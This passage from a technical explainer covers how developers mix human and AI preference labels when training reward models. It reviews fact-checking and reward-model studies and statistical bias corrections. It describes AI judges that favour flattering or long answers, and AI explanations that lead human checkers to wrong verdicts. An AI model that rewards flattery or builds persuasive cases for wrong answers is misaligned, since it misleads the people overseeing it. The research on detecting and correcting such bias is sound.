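Dividing by difficulty uses human time where the AI judge is least reliable. Google DeepMind researchers tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot, now called Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

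For the AI checker, the team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on human demonstrations. The checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. These scores were fairly well calibrated.

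Separately, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked the same sentences. The team then used the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62, and the human majority's verdict otherwise.

| Who decides | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |

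The combination was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. This was because the AI's accuracy fell much further than people's on the uncertain sentences. The gain is modest, with about 30 more sentences labeled correctly out of 1,918. It may also be slightly inflated, because the team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the result. However, a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

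The rule can't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Based on the figures in the table, the AI made about 236 errors. About 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above 0.62, so no person would have seen them.

A developer could have an AI judge vote several times on each response pair, treat the share of votes for the winning response as the judge's confidence, and send low-confidence pairs to people. If the judge tends to pick whichever response comes first, swapping the order between votes would split them, and a person would label the pair. But a consistent bias, such as favoring flattering responses, would probably leave the vote unanimous, so people would never see the pair and correct the label. Developers can reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the high-confidence pairs.

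Each sentence in the DeepMind study had a correct answer, while many response pairs differ only in tone or style. A judge may be unsure about such a pair because people disagree about it, and paying for one more human opinion won't settle the disagreement.

### When AI help misleads people

In the second part of the study, Jain and colleagues gave people the AI checker's output to test whether it made them more accurate on the uncertain sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the output, and a tenth saw none of it. The table shows three of the ten groups. The 45% is an estimate from that group's other figures.

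| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

With the full explanation, people did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. This over-reliance appeared when people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence score. Showing the verdict alone or the reasoning alone didn't significantly lower accuracy. Neither warnings that the output could be misleading nor a bonus for accurate answers prevented over-reliance.

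This is probably because the reasoning is an argument for the AI's conclusion, so when the conclusion is wrong, the reader gets a persuasive case for the wrong answer. A quotation from a web page is still real when the AI has misread it, and a person can read it and reach a different conclusion. Quotations also save people the work of searching, which is the part of fact-checking that crowd workers are most tempted to skip.

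The case for showing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team tested nine versions, and at least one would reach that level of significance by chance nearly one time in five. In a larger follow-up with the evidence version, AI and people combined reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% without assistance. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had already practised.

People labelled more accurately with practice. In a later round, those working without help averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A developer with experienced labellers should therefore test any assistance on those labellers before adopting it.

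ByteDance gave human labellers more direct help when training a model that reads images. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the company's existing reward models ranked the candidate responses first, and labellers started from those rankings. This speeds up the work, but it also shows labellers the model's judgment, which the DeepMind results suggest people may follow too readily. Errors in the old reward model could then enter the new training data as human labels. Having some labellers rank the responses without seeing the suggested ranking would show how much it influences them.

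### Guiding the judge with human judgements

In the fourth arrangement, the AI judge instead receives input from people. HuatuoGPT's judge, for example, saw a doctor's reply. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on training AI agents to handle private information, uses human comments. Two to six people assess two reference responses to each training prompt, and an AI judge reads their assessments before comparing the policy's new responses to that prompt. This method requires human assessments for every prompt, so the researchers also tried using the assessments to train a reward model that can score responses to prompts without them.

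*EnGRICH* (2026) combines a smaller amount of human input with a larger dataset. All 60,000 training pairs have a preference label, but only 12,000 also have a critique derived from human feedback, which gives the reward model reasons for the preference.

Developers can also put a few human-labelled pairs in the judge's prompt as examples. Lee and colleagues got poor results from this. On summaries, eight hand-picked examples reduced the judge's agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%, but on harmlessness, two examples raised it from 69.4% to 72.1% with a shorter prompt. The judge saw the same examples for every pair, and an example about a break-up may not help it judge a summary about a landlord. Choosing new examples for each pair, as a much larger project did, might work better.

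### Skywork-Reward-V2, step by step

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) collected 40 million response pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Most pairs already had a preference label, usually from an AI judge of unknown quality. The team wanted to find out which labels to trust without paying people to read every pair.

They called a label gold if a person had verified it and silver if AI judges had made it with human guidance. Before any labelling, AI models wrote a short description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how to judge that pair. Starting from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs, the team then repeated the following cycle eight times.

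1. They trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
2. They looked for gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice, they retrieved 8 pairs when p was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair at 60% therefore brought in four new pairs, and one at 95% brought in one.
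3. For each new pair, they retrieved up to eight similar gold pairs and put them in the judge's prompt with their human labels. Several AI models then voted, with several samples from each.
4. They added the new labels to the silver set, while people verified more pairs for the gold set.

The cycle concentrates labelling on the reward model's current weaknesses. If the model keeps preferring wrong answers about tax law, the next round will contain more pairs about tax law, and the judges will see how people decided similar cases.

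The eight rounds covered about a million pairs. The team filtered the rest automatically, with no new human labels. They trained a second reward model, the gold reward model, on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept an existing label if the gold reward model and either the main reward model or the AI judges agreed with it. The AI judges were needed only for pairs where the main reward model disagreed with the existing label, which saved most of the cost. In total, 26 million pairs passed curation.

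People checked a random sample of these automatic decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept. When the filter rejected a label, they agreed 92% of the time that the other response was better. Agreement was only 71% and 60% when two older public reward models did the filtering, so the human-verified data made a large difference.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the 14 million rejected labels and adding those pairs to the training data raised the average to 88.6. The panel of AI models that labelled the pairs scored 86.0 when used directly as a judge. It beat both trained models on tests with objectively correct answers but did worse on tests of human preference.

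### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which parts of the process mattered. Both started with a reward model trained on the seed data, and both covered only the first round, because repeating the nine-month process several times would have been impractical. Gains are measured in points on the average benchmark score.

| How the team selected or labelled the new pairs | Gain |
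|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| AI judges without human examples | +0.1 |
| AI judges with similar human-labelled examples | 0.9 above AI judges without them |
| People | +2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| People who also saw the AI-written description | +1.1 |
| People who also had search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

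AI filtering alone brought almost no improvement. This fits the team's finding that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of the dataset hardly helped. AI judges had already labelled much of that public data. Giving the judges retrieved human examples made them more useful, but they were still much less useful than people.

In the second experiment, the same labellers worked under all three conditions, with a different set of pairs for each. When they worked without help, the gain was only 0.4 points, which could be noise, since reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The large gain came when they used tools. Under the full rules, they had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as long as they made the final decision themselves.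 The first experiment's gain of 2.3 points is therefore better evidence for having people work with AI than for using people instead of AI.

This result can be reconciled with the DeepMind study, where people copied the AI's mistakes, because Skywork's labellers were a small trained team with firm rules about checking, and a careful person can verify factual claims and code. The AI-written descriptions helped the labellers know what to look for, but could also have biased them towards the AI models' criteria for a good answer.

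The team's agreement test has a related weakness. AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples matched the gold labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. But the gold labels came from people who had used AI tools and AI-written guidelines, so the test is biased toward methods that work the same way. It therefore can't show that guided judges are more accurate than people.

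The team later repeated the eight rounds with AI judges and the reward model but no human input. The benchmark average ended at 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the version with human labels and guidance. When the team also reversed the rejected labels, the scores were 74.5 and 83.0 respectively. The version without human input had largely stopped improving, while the other was still getting better. This is the strongest result in favour of human input, though it doesn't separate the effect of training on human labels from the effect of showing them to the judges.

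The source and selection of the pairs limit how far the findings apply. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by a variety of AI models, so they aren't samples from the model that a developer is about to train. The process may also work on such samples, but the filtering depended on having millions of existing labels to accept or reject. The labellers also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they couldn't decide on. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, so a developer who mainly cares about tone or taste has less reason to expect the same gains.

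### What $50,000 buys

Estimates of label costs vary widely. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human label, using 2023 prices for GPT-4 and Google's labelling service. Liu and colleagues paid between $0.10 and $0.70 for each human-verified pair, but some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison and a tenth of that for an AI judge.

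For planning, Liu and colleagues assume prices of $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for an AI label with human examples and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. Their example for a $50,000 budget exceeds that amount. It includes 50,000 human-verified pairs for $25,000 and 500,000 AI labels for another $25,000, which leaves no money for the several million filtered pairs it also includes. The plans below use the same prices and stay within the budget.

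| Plan | Human-verified pairs | AI labels with human examples | Automatically filtered pairs | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100,000 ($50,000) | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Mostly people | 80,000 ($40,000) | 100,000 ($5,000) | 500,000 ($5,000) | 680,000 |
| Mostly volume | 40,000 ($20,000) | 200,000 ($10,000) | 2,000,000 ($20,000) | 2,240,000 |

The plan that relies mostly on people looks like the best choice, although nobody has compared the three plans. Liu and colleagues recommend roughly 100,000 human-verified pairs, and this plan comes close while still paying for many AI labels. They also found that about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, so paying for two million filtered pairs may be wasteful. However, the process that produced those 290,000 pairs used far more than 40,000 human labels, and a smaller gold set might produce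 a worse filter.

The best way to combine human and AI labels depends heavily on the price of human work. At $2 per comparison, $40,000 buys 20,000 human labels, and at $5 it buys 8,000. With so few, it makes sense to use them mainly as examples for the judge and as a test set, and to use AI labels for most of the training data. Time can also limit the number of human labels. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 labellers verified 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so 80,000 pairs would take them six to nine months.

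AI labels aren't always cheap either. The $0.06 estimate covers two calls to the judge, one for each order of the responses. A label that combines 30 calls, as in the earlier example with three judge models, would have cost about $0.86 at the same prices, more than the human label. Call prices have fallen since 2023, but a developer should still count every call and every discarded label before assuming that the AI judge is cheaper.

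## What a reward model learns from pooled labels, and how bias is corrected

A developer with 20,000 human labels and several hundred thousand AI labels will usually train one reward model on all of them. The pairwise loss treats both kinds alike, so what the model learns about a pair depends on the share of the pooled labels that favours each response.

Suppose many pairs in a dataset compare a plain, correct answer (A) with a flattering one (B). If a share q of the labels on these pairs favours A, the average loss is smallest when the reward model gives A a probability q of being preferred, which means that A's reward minus B's is ln(q / (1 − q)).

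### Random flips shrink a margin, but bias can reverse it

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels alone learns to score A higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If careless clicks reverse a fifth of the labels at random, A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and the margin falls to 0.75. In general, a flip rate of ρ turns a share p into ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. As long as ρ is below a half, the new share stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the model still ranks the two responses in the same order.

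Flipped labels shrink the margins, and large margins shrink most. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the margin for a 95% preference drops from 2.94 to 1.21, while the margin for a 60% preference drops from 0.41 to 0.24. No margin can exceed 1.39, because even a unanimous preference appears as 80% in the labels. The reward then pulls the policy less strongly towards the best responses, and the drift penalty has relatively more influence.

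A biased AI judge can reverse the reward model's ranking. Suppose four in five people prefer A, the plain answer, to a flattering one. An AI judge biased toward flattery picks A only 40% of the time and supplies 90% of the labels. A's share of the pooled labels is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44%, and the margin is −0.24, so the reward model scores the flattering answer higher.

| AI labels per human label | Share of labels for A | Margin |
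|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 99 | 40.4% | −0.39 |

Buying more AI labels moves the developer down this table. Buying more of both kinds in the same proportion doesn't help either, because it only reduces random variation. With 100 pooled labels in a nine-to-one mix, A would still win a majority about one time in ten. With 10,000 labels, A would almost never win a majority, so the reward model would reliably learn the wrong order.

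### An average over labellers the model can't see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion the labeller had in mind. A reward model gives each response one number, so it has to average over hidden context.

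The paper proves that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory, if it is trained on unlimited labels for randomly chosen pairs and can give any response any score. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning across all the labellers and all the responses it could face.

Even when people supply most of the labels, this average can produce a ranking different from theirs. Suppose people supply 60% of the labels for three answers to one question, and an AI judge supplies the other 40%. A is short and correct, B is correct but padded, and C is wrong and medium in length. People rank them A, B, C. The judge ranks them only by length, from longest to shortest, which gives B, C, A.

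| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, even though 60% of the labels that compare it directly with A favour A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives B a margin of about 0.31 over A, which predicts that B should win 58% of the time. B's high win rate against C raises its score, and the model uses that same score to compare B with A. So even when human labels outnumber AI labels, the result still depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

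Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches the average value labellers place on each response if their deviations from that average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. A tired labeller's slips roughly meet this condition, but a preference for length doesn't, because it raises the value placed on long responses and lowers the value placed on short ones.

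Even unbiased labels don't record how much a labeller cares. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a fifth of the students have low incomes and value that information at 10, while the rest find it distracting and value it at −1. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Similarly, in a mixed pool, the label of an expert who spots a dangerous dose counts the same as that of a judge who mildly prefers the other answer's phrasing.

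The team tested the idea on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then compared how they scored a safe and a harmful reply to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. All these labels came from people, but a pool of human and AI labels has the same structure.

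If the developer has recorded which criterion or labeller produced each label, one remedy is to train separate reward models and combine their scores by an explicit rule. Without such a record, the paper proposes a model that predicts a range of values for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the loss for a pair that A won is

loss = −ln Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

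where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If labels on similar responses conflict, the model can fit them better by widening the spread. The share of variation in value that the responses themselves explained was 0.89 and 0.77 on the two halves and 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected the mixing without being told about it. Another version predicted a full set of probabilities over possible values. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

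The experiments used 2023 models, but the theorems don't depend on the model. A more serious limitation for human and AI labels is that a wide spread indicates disagreement but not who is right. Penalising disputed responses would therefore count against an answer that people like and the AI judge dislikes as much as one that the judge likes and people dislike.

### Simple remedies and what they assume

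Developers who know where each label came from have several options for correcting bias that take little extra work. The table shows each one applied to the pool with nine AI labels for each human label.

| Remedy | Share for A that the model learns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | People and the judge share a standard |
| Count each human label nine times | 60% | The developer knows how far to trust each source |
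| Correct the AI labels for a 20% flip rate | 38% | The judge's errors are random |
| Tag each label with its source, then score with the human tag | 80% | There are enough human labels to learn the difference |

Any weight above three on the human labels restores the right order here, but the developer has to know the judge's bias to work out that threshold. The same weight also applies to every kind of pair, so a weight large enough to outweigh the judge's labels on flattery also discounts its labels on arithmetic, where the judge may be more accurate than people. Uneven weights also make the average noisier. With 10,000 human labels at weight nine and 90,000 AI labels at weight one, the average is about as precise as one based on 36,000 equally weighted labels.

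Soft labels, which record the judge's probability for each response, prevent bias from growing. If the developer replaced the judge's 40% for A with its majority verdict, every AI label would favor B and A's pooled share would fall to 8%. Keeping the 40% leaves A's share at 44%, which is still below half, even though people prefer A. The soft label would have to be 80% to match people, and the developer needs human labels to learn that figure.

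Methods that assume a flip rate try to undo the noise mathematically. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, mention an earlier example, Robust DPO, which assumes that labels flip at a known rate, equally often in each direction. Write ℓ(A) for the pairwise loss if A is the winner and ℓ(B) for the loss if B is. When the label says A, the corrected loss for this kind of noise is

loss = [ (1 − ρ) · ℓ(A) − ρ · ℓ(B) ] / (1 − 2ρ).

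On average this equals the loss on the labels before flipping, so it turns the 68% in the first example back into 80%. With the same ρ of 20%, it turns the 40% from the judge that favours flattery into 33%. This is further from what people want, because the method treats the judge's preference for B as a weakened version of a stronger one, and no flip rate below a half could turn 40% into 80%.

A source tag is a short note in the reward model's input, such as "judged by a person". The model can then learn 80% under one tag and 40% under the other, and the developer uses the human tag for scoring. If the tag added the same constant to both responses' scores, it would cancel out of the difference between them, so the model has to learn to score flattery differently under each tag. It can learn this only from the human labels, and if there are few of them, it may fall back on what it learned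 from the AI judge's labels. The tag also doesn't address disagreements among people.

### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

The AI judge can also label the pairs that people have labelled. This costs little and lets the developer measure how far the judge departs from people. Statisticians call the general technique prediction-powered inference. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace its logic to survey methods from the 1970s, which combined a cheap estimate for a whole population with a correction from a small, careful sample.

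Call the pairs with both kinds of label the shared pairs. The corrected loss is

loss = L_AI(other pairs) + [ L_human(shared pairs) − L_AI(shared pairs) ],

where each L is an average pairwise loss. The bracket estimates the error from using the judge's labels in place of human ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 shared pairs and 9,000 others, all comparing a plain answer (A) with a flattering one. The judge chooses A on 40% of the 9,000. On the shared pairs, people choose A 80% of the time and the judge 40%, a gap of 40 points. Adding that gap to the judge's 40% on the other pairs gives a corrected share of 80%, and the reward model learns the human margin of 1.39. In practice the shared sample will be slightly unusual. If people chose A on 78% of it and the judge on 37%, the gap would be 41 points and the corrected share 81%. The judge's lower share on the sample, 37% compared with 40% on the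 other pairs, helps show that the sample was a little less favourable to A than normal.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use almost the same loss to train image generators, and show what it does to individual labels. The only difference is that their AI term covers all 10,000 pairs. Pairs without a human label keep the judge's probability as their target. For a shared pair, the target is

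judge's probability + (all pairs / shared pairs) × (human label − judge's probability).

Here the ratio is 10. If the judge gives A 40% and the person picks A, the target is 0.4 + 10 × 0.6, or 6.4. If the person picks B, the target is −3.6. These targets average exactly 80% over all 10,000 pairs.

A target of 6.4 isn't a probability, though, so the loss on that pair keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. A large network that can memorise 1,000 pairs could lower the total loss by giving them extreme scores while learning little about the rest. Developers using this correction need to limit training and monitor results on held-out human-labelled pairs.

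The correction also adds noise, sometimes more than it removes. With 1,000 human labels and no AI labels, the estimate of A's share has a standard error of 1.3 points. The full correction raises this to 1.6 points, even in the favourable case where people also choose A on every pair where the judge does. A gentler version multiplies the AI terms by a strength c:

loss = L_human(shared pairs) + c · [ L_AI(other pairs) − L_AI(shared pairs) ].

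Setting c = 1 applies the full correction, and setting c = 0 ignores the AI labels. The best value here is about 0.3, which reduces the error to 1.2 points, barely better than using human labels alone. A good judge helps much more. If the two responses are equally popular and the judge agrees with the human label on 90% of pairs, 1,000 human labels plus many AI labels are about as informative as 2,500 human labels alone.

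All these versions need the shared pairs to be a random sample of the kind of pairs the judge labels. Many projects instead send people the hard cases, where the gap differs from the overall gap. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in ranking chatbots in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method divides each human comparison's contribution by the probability that the platform would select it. If people see half of the hard pairs but only one easy pair in 20, each hard pair they label counts twice and each easy pair 20 times. This method fails when some pairs have no chance of reaching a person, as under the rule in the DeepMind fact-checking study that kept every confident AI verdict without human review.

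The judge must also be checked against human labels it has not learned from. Pham and colleagues warn that a judge fitted to the same labels will match them too well, and the measured gap will shrink towards zero. The same problem applies when the judge's prompt includes human-labelled pairs as examples, as in Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer who wants to combine such prompts with bias correction should keep some human-labelled pairs out of the prompts and measure the gap on those.

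### Debiased preference optimisation

Xia and colleagues apply the correction to DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs. Their main method, debiased DPO, also covers the case where the human-labelled responses come from an older source and the AI-labelled ones from the fine-tuned model. In that case, the judge's bias may differ between the two sets of responses.

The remedy is to give each shared pair a weight w, the same kind of probability ratio that off-policy correction uses to reuse old labels, here with the fine-tuned model on top and the older source underneath. The loss becomes

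loss = L_AI(new pairs) − average of w · [ ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label) ] over the shared pairs.

The older source's probabilities are often unknown, so the team trained a classifier to tell the two sets of pairs apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives a pair a 75% chance of belonging to the new set, the pair's weight is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3.

The theory suggests that a developer needs fewer human labels when the judge disagrees with people less often. Under the paper's stronger conditions, the part of the error that comes from having few human labels scales with √(ν / n), where ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 36% to 9% therefore reduces this part of the error as much as quadrupling the number of human labels. Mistakes in the weights also matter less when the judge rarely disagrees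 with people.

In the experiments, the team gave each judge a bias. One favoured the first response when two film-review continuations had similar scores, another favoured long summaries, and a third favoured dialogue responses to which its own model assigned high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. A fifth of the pairs had target labels. The last column gives results for DPO with target labels on every pair.

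| Task and measure | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: wins over the fine-tuned model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries: wins over the reference, judged by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, judged by GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue: wins over the dataset's preferred response, judged by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
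| Dialogue, judged by GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiased DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on target labels in every setting. On summaries, it also needed fewer target labels than ordinary DPO. With target labels on 10% of pairs, it won 73.4% of comparisons judged by Haiku, slightly more than the 72.5% that ordinary DPO won with 30%. The dialogue gains are less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of nearly two points, and the margins don't include variation between training runs.

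Reweighting added little. On summaries, the estimated weights raised debiased DPO's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6% under Haiku and from 73.6% to 74.1% under GPT-6 Luna. Both differences are within the margin of error. A second method, which does not use the Bradley-Terry model, beat its uncorrected counterpart on summaries under Haiku but not under GPT-6 Luna.

Models supplied the "human" labels for the training pairs in these experiments. Haiku labelled the summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model labelled the film reviews. The results therefore show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's biased ones. The main comparisons also leave out a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with target labels, so they show that correcting the AI labels works better than pooling them uncorrected, but not that adding AI labels improves on using the target labels alone.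 All the tests trained policies, and although the same correction can be applied unchanged to a reward model's loss, its benefit there needs separate evidence.

### The floor under unbiased corrections

ABC-Align, from the University of Washington, starts from a limit shared by all prediction-powered corrections. For their errors to average out to zero (that is, to be unbiased), these corrections must give the human labels full weight, so they also keep the noise in those labels. The AI labels can cancel only the part of that noise that the judge's verdicts predict.

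Frankel and colleagues write the remaining error, as an expected squared error, as at least S / n, where n is the number of human labels and

S = σ² − C² / σ_f².

Here σ² is the variance of the training signal from one human label, σ_f² is the variance of the signal from one AI label, and C is the covariance of the two signals on the same pair. Adding AI labels does not lower this floor. In the flattery example with 1,000 human labels, the best unbiased correction has a standard error of 1.17 points with 9,000 AI labels and 1.15 points with a million.

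If the AI judge is nearly right, accepting its small bias can give a more accurate estimate than removing it. Suppose people prefer response A 80% of the time, the judge prefers it 79% of the time, and there are only 100 human labels. Using the judge alone gives a bias of one point, while using the human labels alone gives a typical error of four points.

ABC-Align therefore mixes three training signals. They come from the human labels, from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and from the judge's labels on the other pairs. Their weights are a, 1 − a − b and b. The bias that remains is (1 − a) · B, where B is the judge's bias. Setting a to 1 gives the unbiased corrections, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 trains on the judge alone. With plentiful AI labels, the weights that minimise the expected squared error are

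a = B² / (B² + S / n) and b = (1 − a) + a · C / σ_f².

The table shows the results for 100 human labels, assuming that the judge's verdict on a pair doesn't help predict the person's (so C is zero).

| Judge prefers A | Bias | a | b | Typical error with these weights | Typical error of the best unbiased method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 point | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points |
| 76% | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
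| 40% | 40 points | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

The method relies almost entirely on AI labels when the judge is good, but reverts to human labels with the judge that favors flattery. The gain is largest when the judge's bias is smaller than the noise in the human labels, which is also when the bias is hardest for a developer to detect.

Nobody knows B in advance, so the method adjusts a and b after every training step. It splits each batch of human-labelled pairs in two and compares the halves, so that random noise in one half isn't mistaken for bias. In the reward model experiments, each batch had only 16 human-labelled pairs and 128 pairs with only AI labels, so the team smoothed these estimates over many steps.

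During training, n in the formula is 16, the number of human-labelled pairs in a batch, not the total number of human labels. Noise partly cancels out across batches, and smaller training steps reduce it further, but bias shifts every step in the same direction. A rule that minimises the error of each step may therefore accept more bias than is good for the finished model. The appendix describes a variant that keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts it.

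### ABC-Align's reward model results

Frankel and colleagues built reward models on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They froze the backbone and trained only the score head, the small component that outputs the reward. For data, they used Skywork's first preference collection, which has about 80,000 pairs. They treated the recorded preferences as human labels, kept 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and hid the rest.

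Most tests simulated the judge by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the hidden labels at random. In the hardest setting, with 1% human labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for the best unbiased correction and 64% for training on the human labels alone. But random flips leave the order of responses intact, so plain pooling ought to cope with them fairly well. These are therefore mild tests of bias correction, and ABC-Align's seven-point lead over the best unbiased correction is larger than the theory would suggest.

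A smaller test used other reward models as judges, with 5% human labels. These judges make systematic errors, such as favoring length or formatting.

| Judge | Agreement with the dataset's labels | Human labels only | Plain pooling | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
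| Untrained score head | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Plain pooling becomes less accurate as the judge gets worse, and with the two weakest judges it is less accurate than using the human labels alone. ABC-Align is the most accurate method in every row. In the bottom row, adding labels from an untrained judge raised ABC-Align's accuracy from 66% to 71%, even though such a judge has no information about preferences. Those five points must come from something else, perhaps a side effect of the method on how the score head trains, and the same effect could account for part of the gain in the other rows. Another experiment, with 5% human labels and 10% flips, reached only about 68%, which is hard to reconcile with 77% in a setting with fewer human labels and twice as many flips.

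Most of the "human" labels also did not come from people. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part of the collection, which the same group has since superseded with a much larger version. An earlier reward model called ArmoRM picked the winners in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73%, and GPT-4 labelled another 10%. The remaining 13,930 pairs, or 17%, are listed as human, but 6,709 of these are safety pairs in which a rule picked the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the answer otherwise. Only the 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, about 9% of the total, rest on people's ratings of both responses. A 1% sample of the collection, some 800 labels, would include about 70 of these.

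ABC-Align learned from a small trusted sample to recover the preferences in one collection, which a reward model had mainly chosen. This is a reasonable test of the statistics, but it doesn't show how the method would handle disagreements between people and a current AI judge, which may be harder to detect from a few hundred labels.

The held-out accuracy may also reflect a formatting flaw in the data. *RM-R1* (2025), a project on reward models that reason before judging, found that in about 30% of the collection, a stray formatting marker appears in every rejected response and in no preferred response. If the marker was still in the copy used for ABC-Align, a reward model that learned only to penalise it would get all of those pairs right and half of the others, for a total of 65%, which is about the accuracy of the models trained on human labels alone.

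The lead is smaller in tests on other data, which avoid this shortcut. With 5% human labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align scored 69.2% on RewardBench, compared with 67.0% for the unbiased correction, 64.8% for plain pooling and 61.1% for human labels alone. On three further measures, two of human preference and one of choosing correct maths answers, ABC-Align led the unbiased correction by 2.4 to 3.9 points. All four RewardBench scores are far below the 90% or more that fully trained reward models had reached by 2024.

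## Building the reward model on the fine-tuned model's backbone

Correcting the labels changes only what a reward model learns from its training pairs. Its scores also depend on its initial weights, nearly all of which come from an existing language model. Developers usually copy these weights from the fine-tuned model, so the reward model and the policy start out as the same network. The reward model therefore inherits a lot of knowledge from the fine-tuned model, along with any mistakes and biases it has.

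### From a network that writes to one that scores

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and dozens of layers then revise that list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final list has 4,096 numbers. An output layer with about 525 million weights turns it into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next.

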